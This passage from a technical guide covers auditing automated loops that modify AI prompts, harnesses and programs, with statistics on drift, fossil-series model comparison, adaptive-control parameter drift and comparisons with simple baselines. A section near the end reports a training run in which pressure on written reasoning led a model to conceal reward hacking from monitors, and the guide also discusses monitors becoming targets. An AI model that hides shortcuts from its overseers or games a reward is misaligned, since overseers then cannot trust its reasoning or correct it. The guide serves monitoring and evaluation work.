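where the first term comes from directed movement and the second from noise. On a plot with logarithmic axes, directed movement has a slope of 2, a random walk has a slope of 1, and parameters that have settled have a slope of 0. The method reduces γ when the slope falls below a threshold, such as 0.6. It matched the best-suited method on several standard problems without tuning, but Pesme and colleagues did not prove that it always acts at the right time.

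They also trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, using a simpler rule that reduces the learning rate when the distance stops growing. Test accuracy levelled off around epoch 50, but the distance kept growing until about epoch 150. Reducing the learning rate at epoch 50 led to lower final accuracy than waiting for the rule, which acted at about epoch 140. Directed change can therefore still be useful while the score is flat.

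A modification loop also needs a check for a slope of 1. In Pesme and colleagues' problems, the gradient of the loss pulls the parameters back towards the optimum, so they eventually settle. A loop that drifts among equally good versions has no such pull, so its slope can stay near 1, and a threshold of 0.6 would then never flag it.

### Three models from the fossil record

Palaeontologists face a similar problem when they measure a trait, such as shell width, in successive layers of rock. The palaeontologist Gene Hunt, in *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, compares three statistical models of such a series:

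- Directional change: each step comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².
- Random walk: the same, with μ = 0.
- Stasis: the values vary independently around a fixed mean θ, with variance ω.

Suppose the trait changes by ΔY over T time steps, and its measured values before and after have standard errors e₁ and e₂. Under the first model, the variance of the observed change is v = Tσ² + e₁² + e₂², and the log-likelihood is

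ℓ = −½ ln(2πv) − (ΔY − Tμ)²/(2v).

Adding ℓ over all the transitions gives the log-likelihood of the series, ln L, and the fitted μ and σ² are the values that make it largest. A model with more parameters nearly always fits better, so Hunt compares the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion:

AICc = −2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1),

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Lower is better. A model whose AICc is Δ above the lowest gets a weight proportional to e^(−Δ/2), and the weights of all the models add up to 1.

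In a 2007 study, Hunt applied the method to 251 series from 53 lineages. Directional change was the best model for 5% of the series, a random walk for 49% and stasis for 46%. We therefore shouldn't assume that a long series of changes has a direction, though these shares don't show how often modification loops make directed changes.

### Applying the models to successive versions

The invented runs below record the number of rules in an agent's prompt, starting with 20 and followed by ten kept changes. The log gives these numbers exactly, so the measurement errors are zero. If every model takes the first value as given, AICc becomes, apart from a constant,

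10 ln V + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(9 − k),

where V is the model's average squared error. For directional change, V is the variance of the steps around their mean. For a random walk, it is the average squared step, and for stasis, it is the variance of the ten later values around their mean.

In run A, the steps are +3, −1, +4, +1, +4, −1, +4, +3, −1 and +4. V is 4.6 for directional change, 8.6 for a random walk and 33.6 for stasis. The corresponding AICc values are 21.0, 24.0 and 40.9.

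| Run | Number of rules | R | Directional | Random walk | Stasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 23 22 26 27 31 30 34 37 36 40 | 0.77 | 82% | 18% | below 0.1% |
| B | 20 23 22 18 19 23 22 26 23 22 26 | 0.23 | 9% | 38% | 53% |
| C | 20 24 20 24 20 24 20 24 20 24 20 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.4% |

The evidence that Run A is directed is fairly good. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of signs for its steps, only 34 (3.3%) produce a net change of 20 or more rules in either direction. Run B has steps of the same sizes with some signs reversed, and ten changes are too few to tell whether it is wandering or staying near one level. Run C oscillates, but the method classifies it as stasis because its values stay within fixed limits. An investigator should therefore check for exact repeats first.

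The investigator should choose the trait before looking at the run or correct for the number of traits tested.

### When model comparison goes wrong

Tests on short series favour the random walk. Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024) simulated series of each kind in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* and applied Hunt's software to them. With five points, the software classified every directional series as a random walk, although the expected trend was about seven times the random spread. The penalty for extra parameters probably explains this. If the starting value counts as a parameter, AICc with five points penalises directional change by 20 more than a random walk. With more than 25 points, the software correctly identified stasis with a weight above 90%.

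Longer series did not help in the same way when the true process was a random walk. With 200 points, the random walk model's average weight fell to about 60%, and the directional model received the other 40%. The directional model includes the random walk as a special case, so it always fits at least as well, and in a long series the AICc penalty for its extra parameter is only 2 points. The random walk's weight therefore can't exceed about 73%. Choosing the model with the lower AICc would label about 16% of long random walks as directional, so a claim of direction needs a larger difference in AICc.

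Measurement error is a further problem. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, simulated directional series with errors of realistic size. The estimates of the mean step were correct on average, but in 397 of 1,000 simulations with regular sampling the estimated step variance was negative, which a true variance cannot be. Setting it to zero turns the model into a straight line plus measurement error. With irregular sampling, the fitted slope could differ by up to 50% from that of a standard regression method that allows for both kinds of variation. A loop has this problem when the trait is a measured behaviour, such as the share of requests an agent refuses, but not when it is a recorded setting.

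A search can also have a direction that these models miss. Hunt describes fossil sticklebacks from a lake bed with countable yearly layers. Independent evidence indicated that natural selection had reduced their armour, but many tests found no direction. A model in which the trait moves towards an optimum fitted far better than a random walk, with a weight above 99%. The average step in this model is proportional to the remaining distance, so the trait changes quickly at first and then fluctuates around the optimum. Many modification loops have the same diminishing returns, and a test of the whole run would mix a short directed phase with a long directionless one.

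Change may also come in one jump between two stable periods. One researcher had described a series of trilobites as changing in pulses, and another had described it as changing gradually. Hunt's method gave a weight of 51% to a single jump, 38% to a random walk and 12% to steady directional change, so the dispute could not be settled from the data. Such a question may be easier to settle for a loop, because its log also contains the edit that caused the jump.

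### A neutral shadow of the run

A loop's changes rarely match a textbook random walk. Language models tend to produce some edits more than others, so even a loop that doesn't use scores may move in a consistent direction. A neutral shadow accounts for this by using a copy of the loop as the baseline, identical except that variants survive at random. Mark Bedau and colleagues introduced the method in the 1990s for computer simulations of evolution.

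For a modification loop, the procedure has four steps:

1. From the real log, compute the share of working candidates that the loop accepted at each stage of the run.
2. Start again from the same version with the same proposer and instructions. Accept working candidates at random, with the same probability at each stage.
3. Repeat this at least 19 times.
4. Compare the real run with the shadows on net distance, number of distinct versions and held-out score.

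If selection has no effect, the real run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of coming first out of 20.

Suppose the prompt grew by 420 words in the real run and by 300 to 450 words in 19 shadows. The growth is directed, but the proposer's tendency to add text is enough to explain it. If held-out accuracy rose by 6 points in the real run and changed by −4 to +2 points in the shadows, selection probably improved the system. The comparison needs held-out scores because a loop that overfits its search set would also beat its shadows on that set.

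Replaying the recorded proposals works for simple numerical steps, such as adding 0.1 to a setting. A code edit may no longer apply once the shadow has accepted different changes, so the proposer has to write new edits. If the proposer normally reads scores or failure reports, the investigator must decide what to show it. Showing it the real results leaves its judgement intact, so the comparison tests only the acceptance rule. Shuffling the results among candidates also tests how the proposer uses feedback, but may confuse it in ways that the real run never did.

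A shadow can take much less compute than the original run if the proposer doesn't read results. Because the shadow's decisions are random, only the final versions need scores, though each candidate must still be checked to confirm that it works. Most of the savings disappear if the proposer reads results.

### Distances that stop growing

Text distances are less reliable than distances between numbers. Normalised edit distance, for example, cannot exceed 1. Suppose a loop rewrites a different tenth of a prompt each round and never restores old text. After ten rounds, none of the original text remains and the net distance is at its maximum. After 100 rounds, the path length is 10, so R is at most 0.1, the value expected from a random walk, even if every edit served the same purpose.

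Computing R over short stretches, before the distance gets close to 1, reduces this problem. So does comparing R with the values from neutral shadows, since the same limit applies to them. Edit distance still does not measure changes in meaning, since changing "always" to "never" in one rule may alter an agent's behaviour more than rewording the whole prompt.

A system can also change in a consistent direction without improving. The prompt in the *STEVE* example grew longer while its accuracy fell, and even a steady rise in the score can reflect hidden drift.

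### Progress that looks like oscillation

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a run because it oscillates. Neural-network training often oscillates while the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, keeps falling. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side.

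*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that in real networks, the curvature of the loss changes during training. The sharpness, which is the highest curvature in any direction, rises until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size (a limit of 200 for a step size of 0.01). Training then becomes unstable but continues to reduce the loss, and the instability keeps the sharpness from rising further. Lowering η lets the sharpness rise again until it reaches the new limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, reproduced this behaviour in a simple function and analysed why the loss can oscillate and still converge in the long run.

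A two-setting example shows how this makes the path-length ratio misleading. Suppose the loss is 10x² + ½y², η = 0.1, and the settings start at x = 1, y = 10. Each step changes x to −x and y to 0.9y. After 100 steps, x is back at 1, y is almost 0, and the loss has fallen from 60 to 10. The net distance is 10 and the path length is about 201, so R is 0.05, half the value expected from a random walk.

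Averaging each pair of consecutive versions cancels the movement in x and leaves only the steady movement in y, so R becomes 1. Prompts and programs can't be averaged, but comparing every second version has the same effect. For longer cycles, the interval should match the cycle's length.

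## Detecting changes that the score does not register

A run can pass every test described so far while the system gets worse on cases that the evaluation leaves out. Control engineers have dealt with a simple form of this problem, called parameter drift, since the 1980s. They found that an adaptive controller, which adjusts its own settings while running a machine, could move those settings far from the correct values while the machine seemed to run well.

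### Settings that the tests cannot tell apart

Suppose a model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, and the correct settings are a = 1 and b = 1. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every test, the prediction depends only on the sum a + b. The settings (11, −9) have the same sum as (1, 1), so they also get a perfect score. But on the input (1, 0), they give 11 instead of 1.

A loop that accepts ties can reach such settings by chance. Suppose each change adds 1 to one setting and subtracts 1 from the other, with both directions equally likely. The score stays the same, so the loop accepts every change, and after 100 changes each setting is typically about 10 away from where it started. Gradient steps on exactly equal inputs wouldn't do this, because they change both settings by the same amount, but in real controllers, noise and other disturbances push the settings apart.

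Sufficiently varied inputs prevent this, and engineers call the condition persistent excitation. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) defines it for an input vector Φ that changes over time. There must be a window length T and a number α > 0 such that

∫ₜᵗ⁺ᵀ Φ(τ)Φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI for every starting time t.

For separate tests, the integral becomes a sum. The condition requires that, for every direction w of length 1 in which the settings could change, the squares of w·Φ add up to at least α over the tests in each window. If every input is (1, 1), the sum is zero for (1, −1)/√2, the direction in which the settings drifted. If the inputs alternate between (1, 1) and (1, 0), the sum over two tests is at least 0.38 for every direction, so any change to the settings alters at least one prediction.

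The condition must hold in every window, so varied tests at the start of a run give no protection later. When it holds and nothing disturbs the system, a standard adaptive rule brings the settings to their correct values. The inputs must vary enough relative to the size of any disturbances, according to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021).

Any behaviour of a prompt or program that the tests never exercise can drift. For example, if no test case used in the search involves a cancelled order, an edit can change how an agent handles cancellations without affecting the score.

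### Bursts after a long quiet period

Parameter drift can end in a burst, a sudden large swing after a long stretch of normal operation. Espana and Praly (1993) credit *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) with an early explanation, which is that reference signals that are not persistently exciting cause bursts when there are random disturbances. In the same decade, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that adaptive controllers could become unstable when their models left out fast dynamics of the real machine. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) discusses both problems and describes the Rohrs example as an attempt to discredit adaptive control altogether.

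Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a small example that involves no randomness. A controller tries to keep an output y at a target y₀. It adjusts an estimate θ̂ of one property θ of the machine but ignores a constant disturbance a. The next output is

y′ = (θ − θ̂)y + a + y₀.

The output stays on target when the estimate θ̂ equals θ + a/y₀, because the error in the estimate then exactly cancels the disturbance. For θ = 1.5, a = 0.9 and y₀ = 1, the estimate settles at 2.4 instead of 1.5, and nobody looking only at the output could tell that it is wrong.

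But the wrong estimate leaves the system close to instability. Each step turns a small deviation from the target into one about 0.9 times as large in the opposite direction, so deviations die out slowly. If the disturbance is slightly larger (above about 0.95 with Åström's other settings), deviations grow instead. The output swings more and more widely until the varied data bring the estimate back down. The output then settles, the estimate returns towards its wrong value, and another burst follows. A long run of good results on similar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the settings are right.

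The most direct remedy is to vary the inputs on purpose, for example by adding a small test signal, so that wrong settings cause visible errors early. Another remedy is a dead zone, which works like the dead band described earlier. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) takes a related approach, ending adaptation based on performance.

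Engineers can also pull the settings towards a reference value, a method called σ-modification. In the tie-accepting example, removing 10% of the distance from the starting settings before each change would keep the typical distance near 2.3, however long the run lasted. However, the pull also acts on correct changes. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) warns that the settings are then no longer reliable estimates of the true values, and that the size of the remaining error depends on those true values, which the controller doesn't know.

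A modification loop that requires candidates to win by a margin already has a dead zone. It can also imitate a pull toward a trusted version by preferring whichever candidate is closer to that version when two scores are about equal. These rules slow drift among equally scored versions, but they can't stop a change that raises the score and does damage elsewhere.

### What an automatic gate can guarantee

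*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any automatic acceptance test for such changes can guarantee. The paper treats the incumbent and the candidate as programs, and the test, or gate, as a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects the candidate. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The paper shows that no gate can be both for every possible program.

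The proof constructs a candidate that defeats the gate:

1. Let a program's true score be 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent outputs 0.
2. Write a candidate that runs the gate on the incumbent and on itself.
3. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0. The gate has accepted a program that is no better.
4. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1. The gate has rejected a real improvement.

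Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that a program can refer to its own code. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways around the result. A gate that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals fails too, because the list can contain a candidate that does the opposite of what the gate predicts. Random decisions don't help, because if a gate were right with probability at least 2/3 on every pair of programs, a computer could simulate all its possible coin flips to produce a perfect gate that uses no randomness. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but that candidate still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, but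 the person may still decide incorrectly.

The guarantees are possible again if testing is limited. If the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps and considers a fixed number of candidates, it can try them all. It will never accept a candidate that doesn't improve the score measured within T steps, and it will find one that does if the list contains one. The earlier trick fails because the gate takes more than T steps to run, so a candidate that runs the gate can't finish in time.

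These theorems are of little direct use for predicting how often an ordinary loop makes mistakes, because they concern the worst case over all programs. Almost every practical loop has time limits and a finite number of candidates, so it falls in the setting where the guarantees hold. A language model that edits a prompt is unlikely to produce the self-referring candidate by accident. Moser and colleagues state that useful gates can exist in restricted settings and that self-improvement remains possible. They also note that their first theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide nontrivial questions about what other programs compute. Their more practical warning is in their analysis of repeated updates under a time limit.

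### How the score can rise while true quality falls

Guarantees about the measured score don't apply to true quality, even when every measurement is exact. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of programs and 2k tasks. Each update speeds up one correct answer and loses another that was correct but too slow to count.

Suppose there are six tasks, each with a time limit of 10 seconds. The first version solves all six but takes 15 seconds on each, so its score is zero.

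| Version | Correct within 10 seconds | Correct after 15 seconds | Wrong | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each version does score higher than the last, so the gate accepts all three updates, but true quality falls from six to three. Repeating the evaluations or requiring stronger statistical evidence wouldn't help, because the chain contains no noise, self-reference or attempt to cheat.

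Evaluating the versions again with a limit of 20 seconds gives scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3, which reveals the loss. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the short limit for most rounds and occasionally using a longer one. If a loop scores one candidate per round, evaluating the incumbent with four times the usual limit every 20 rounds adds about 20% to evaluation time.

A larger budget reveals only the losses that fall within it. In this example, a limit of 12 seconds would have shown nothing, and slower answers could make the same example work against any fixed limit. Varying the limit between audits helps, as does raising other limits, such as conversation length or the number of files in a coding task. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast quality could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of larger evaluations.

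The example is extreme, since few users would choose a measure that scores a perfect version of the system at zero. It proves that such a chain is possible, but only monitoring can show whether a particular run contains one.

### Five checks outside the score

An audit might take place every 20 accepted changes and before any release. It has five parts:

1. Compare the current version with the first version as well as the previous one.
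2. Use test cases that have played no part in any choice, and change them between audits.
3. Count the answers that changed, even if the score stayed the same.
4. Record the size and running cost of the system.
5. Have people read a sample of the outputs.

Comparing the current version with the first catches losses that are too small to detect one at a time. With 200 cases and two versions that disagree on 20% of them, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 9 points, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. A loss of half a point per change would go unnoticed in almost every comparison with the previous version. After 20 such changes, the system would be 10 points worse than at the start, which the same 200 cases could reveal.

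When the cases change, scores from different batches may not be comparable, because one batch may be easier than another. Running both versions on every new batch solves this, but it requires keeping the first version in working order, along with its tools and model.

Counting the cases whose results changed reveals differences that cancel out in the average score. Two versions can each solve 80 of 100 cases but fail on entirely different ones, so 40 results differ. Some changes are only sampling noise. If a system solves a case 80% of the time, two runs of the same version give different results on it 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. An investigator should therefore run the old version twice and use the number of changes between those runs as a baseline.

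This count doesn't require correct answers, so it can include real user requests that nobody has graded. In the two-setting example, a jump from 1 to 11 on the input (1, 0) would stand out even to someone who didn't know which answer was right. Ungraded requests are often much easier to collect than graded cases, and they are more likely to include situations the designers of the search set didn't think of.

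Prompt length, tool calls, tokens per task, running time and refusal rate are easy to record. A steadily growing prompt may be filling up with special cases, as in the *STEVE* example. An agent that starts making fewer tool calls may have become more efficient or may have stopped checking its work, so the outputs need a closer look.

People can notice problems that no test covers. If 5% of outputs have a problem that a reader would recognise, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Readers should see outputs from the first and current versions mixed together without labels, or they may find the differences they expect. A second sample, drawn from cases whose answers changed but whose scores didn't, is more likely to reveal new behaviour, but readers can't use it to estimate how common a problem is.

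### Correct answers with the wrong evidence

A system can also give the same correct answers for worse reasons. *VISIONSI* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions about images and draw boxes around the regions they consider relevant. A loop edited the agents' harnesses and selected versions based on whether their answers were correct. The paper uses the term "evidence drift" for an edit that the loop keeps because it improves the answers, even though it makes the boxes less accurate.

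They measured how much the boxes overlapped with boxes people had drawn. The measure is the area the two sets share divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

When asked what a bus was made of, the model correctly answered "metal" with both the initial harness and the one produced by GEPA, a prompt optimizer. With the initial harness, the overlap between the model's box and the bus was 0.53. With GEPA's harness, the model drew its box around a nearby bicycle, and the overlap was zero. When the researchers blurred the image, the model changed its answer to rubber or plastic with the initial harness but still answered "metal" with GEPA's. GEPA's prompt included "metal" as an example answer to questions about materials.

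If an edit helps the agent use the image better, most of its advantage should disappear when blurring makes the image unreadable. Across three models, GEPA raised accuracy by 7.3 points, and 3.8 points of that gain remained after blurring. For Qwen3.5-2B, the gain was 7.2 points on the original images and 7.1 under the strongest blur.

The same test can work for other agents. An investigator can remove the document from a question about a document, or the source file from a coding task, and check whether the new version still beats the old one. A gain that remains isn't necessarily bad, because the agent may have learned from an edit to use the required format. But it isn't evidence that the agent has become better at reading documents or code.

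Accuracy rose while the boxes stayed about as poor as before, which is a weaker result than the name "evidence drift" suggests. On a set of questions about robot manipulation, GEPA raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-2B from 17.1% to 29.0%, while the average overlap rose slightly from 10.5% to 10.9%. Hyperagents, a system that can also edit its own improvement procedure, raised accuracy to 17.6% and lowered the overlap to 10.1%. The percentages are consistent with 210 questions, so Hyperagents' accuracy gain amounts to one extra correct answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often accepted edits made the boxes worse, and that a box can't prove which part of an image the model used.

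Their remedy adds credit for the boxes to the score. The model first draws a reference box with knowledge of the correct answer. This reference may be wrong, so the method checks it by blurring the whole image and then only the reference box. The credit is

credit = tanh(r/τ) × m × overlap with the reference,

where r is the fall in the model's log-odds for the correct answer when the whole image is blurred, τ is the median of the positive values of r in training, and m is the share of that fall that comes from blurring only the box. The loop then averages this credit with 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. If r equals τ, m is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.5, the credit is 0.19. A correct answer then scores 0.60, compared with 0.50 if the agent's box misses the reference.

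The full method also groups similar questions. With GEPA, it raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 67.0% and average overlap from 36.4% to 47.2% over four models and five kinds of images. On the robot questions, removing only the box credit lowered overlap from 37.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy fell only from 34.8% to 32.4%, a difference of five questions. The loop therefore improved the boxes mainly when they earned credit.

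### Combining several signals in a drift index

An investigator with many monitors may want to combine them into one number, as Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) do in *SAHOO* with their Goal Drift Index. The index weights changes in meaning at 0.38, the statistical distribution of outputs at 0.29, structure at 0.21 and vocabulary at 0.12. The researchers learned these weights from people's judgements of drift in a small calibration experiment and set an alarm threshold of 0.44.

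Qwen3-8B went through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks, 63 of each kind. Besides the index, the system checked for compliance with explicit rules, such as requiring valid code and forbidding invented facts.

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
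| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The rule checks were far more informative than the index. Average drift was only slightly higher on the truthfulness task than on mathematics, yet all 170 violations occurred on the truthfulness task, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. All three averages were well below the threshold, which the weights may partly explain. If each part runs from 0 to 1 and the index is their weighted sum, a complete change in meaning with no other change gives 0.38, too low to trigger the alarm.

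The calibration data were also limited, with 18 tasks and three cycles each. The main results do not show how much drift the safeguards prevented, because the safeguards were active in those runs.

Other figures in the paper contradict one another. It reports twice that 173 of 189 tasks converged, but gives the share as 27.5% in one place and 91.5%, the correct figure, in the other. It also counts 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for every task, although its rules would have stopped converged tasks much earlier. Because of these errors, its conclusions about when improvement levels off are unreliable. Of the 170 times that quality fell back, 117 came from a single oscillating task, which is still a useful example of what an average can hide.

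### False alarms

A drift index measures change, and a system can't improve without changing. Most differences in wording, layout or the order of tool calls are harmless, so a sensitive monitor will produce many false alarms.

Suppose 5 of 100 accepted changes do harm that the score misses, and a monitor flags 80% of these and 10% of the harmless changes. It raises about 13 or 14 alarms, only four of them real. Adding monitors increases the number of false alarms. Ten independent monitors, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, would together flag 40% of harmless changes.

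An alarm should lead to a closer look, not an automatic rejection. The investigator can first repeat the measurement, since many alarms will be noise, and then read the outputs that changed. The run can also be compared with its neutral shadows, which are copies that accept changes at random. If the shadows change as much in tone or format as the real run, the proposer's habits are enough to explain the change. Violating certain rules, such as a ban on deleting user data, does justify an automatic stop, because a violation is harmful whatever the average behaviour.

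### When a monitor becomes a target

If a monitor's results are used to decide which changes to keep, the monitor becomes part of the score. The loop can then produce changes that pass the monitor without fixing the problem the monitor was meant to detect.

A training run at Google shows how a model can change in ways its score does not register. The company's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task. If training also acts on the reasoning, the model can learn to change its written reasoning instead of its behavior.

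Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a run that the company analysed to estimate how training affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

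If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to about 80. Anyone who counted only the suspicious terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased by about a quarter.

In a comparable run after the reasoning had been hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. The evidence comes from only one comparison and a small run that wasn't part of any production model. The run also changed the model's weights, whereas many modification loops edit only the harness. Still, a proposer that reads why its earlier candidates failed could similarly learn to write prompts that discourage an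 agent from mentioning shortcuts.

To reduce this risk, some monitors should stay outside the loop, with their results hidden from both the proposer and the acceptance rule. Jin and colleagues did this when they added credit for the boxes. The loop used reference boxes drawn by the model, and only the final evaluation used boxes drawn by people. If the agent had only learned to match the model's mistakes, its overlap with the human boxes would not have improved.

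People can accidentally break this separation by reverting a change whenever a private monitor looks bad. The versions that remain are then the ones that pass that monitor, even though the proposer never saw a result. One such reversal does little harm, but after dozens the monitor needs new cases or a replacement. The log should record which monitor led to each reversal so that an investigator can tell which monitors are still independent.

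## Comparing the loop with simpler uses of the same budget

A system can do better on new tasks without being better designed. If a loop changes an agent so that it answers every question five times and takes the majority answer, accuracy may rise, but running the original agent five times and taking the majority answer could have achieved the same without any search. A loop may also find a good version only because it tried hundreds of them, in which case random changes might have worked as well.

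Checking for this takes four steps:

1. Match the budget. Add up what the loop spent on proposals, evaluations and failed candidates, and separately measure what the final version costs per task.
2. Give the original system repeated attempts at each task, and choose among its answers with a vote, a judge or any tests the loop could use.
3. Run a search without guidance, using the same proposer but hiding earlier results from it, or choosing settings at random.
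4. Test the best version from each method on held-out tasks, repeating whole runs because results vary between them.

### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Two searches with the same number of candidates can use very different amounts of computation. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) analysed 600 runs of evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far. The runs covered five tasks and three search methods. For comparison, a model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone. Each of these programs used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, while each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 because its prompt included earlier programs.

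With the same number of tokens, the best evolved program scored at most 5% higher than the best independent one in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. It scored 23% to 28% higher in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

Matching tokens reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%, less than the difference in cost suggests, because extra independent programs added little by that stage. Inspecting the programs changed the results more. On a transaction-scheduling task, one evolved program seemed to be five times as good as the baseline, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Excluding such programs reduced the average advantage to 2%. The comparison used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and evolution was still improving at that point,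 so a larger budget might favour it more.

Comparing methods at a single budget can also rank them wrongly. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that on one task, the method that looked worst with one run was best with forty.

### Searching without guidance

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two simple searches. One asks a model for many independent programs. The other shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, without favouring those that scored well. With $20 per problem, the first matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the second did so on six. These counts are rough because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

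The loop and the simpler method need the same instructions as well as the same budget. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints about the problem, but in one of three when the prompt contained little expert knowledge.

Gideoni and colleagues also used search methods to design agents that answer questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. On new questions, every design did worse than asking the model several times and taking a majority vote. When they re-evaluated the most promising designs more thoroughly before choosing one, the chosen design did about as well as a majority vote among ten answers.

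Seeing earlier results can make a proposer worse. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) had a language model write agents for four question-answering benchmarks. The best agents averaged 52.2% on test questions when the model saw all its earlier designs, 55.9% when it saw only the seven initial ones, and 55.2% when it saw the seven highest-scoring ones. With three runs per method, 55.9% and 55.2% are too close to rank.

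Guided search sometimes beats random choices. *research loops and self-improvement* (2026) compares three coding agents with a program that picks hyperparameters at random, in a loop modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch. Over ten runs each, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark outperformed the random program, while GPT-5.3 Codex did worse. Accepting a higher share of changes did not reliably produce a better final model. The agents could also change the model's architecture, so part of their advantage may come from having more options. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity, evolutionary search kept improving over 64 proposals, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. The two methods were compared at equal numbers of proposals, but their token use was not matched.

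### Harness evolution on Terminal-Bench

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared four ways to use five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and picks one.
- Sequential refinement lets each attempt build on a summary of the previous one.
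- Harness evolution tries five successive versions of one harness, shared by all tasks.
- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs each with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded.

| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests | With unit tests, any of five attempts |
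|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, the models had to judge their own work. Harness evolution scored 0.8 points below the starting harness. That difference is well within the noise, because GPT-5.4 mini's score with the unchanged starting harness differed by 2.5 points between the two experiments. Parallel sampling's 4.9-point lead over harness evolution is better evidence, because parallel sampling was ahead with all three models. The budget includes attempts at tasks but not the computation used to analyse those attempts and edit the harness, so it probably favours harness evolution.

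In the comparison with unit tests, the gap between 69.7 for harness evolution and 82.0 for parallel sampling exaggerates the difference in quality. Parallel sampling used the tests to pick a correct answer from five attempts, while harness evolution was scored on single attempts. A user without tests for a new task could not reach 82.0 this way. If any success in five attempts counts for both methods, the gap is only 3 points and comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini. The other two models averaged 86% with either method, so changing the harness between attempts made little difference for them. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that most of the benefit came from trying repeatedly.

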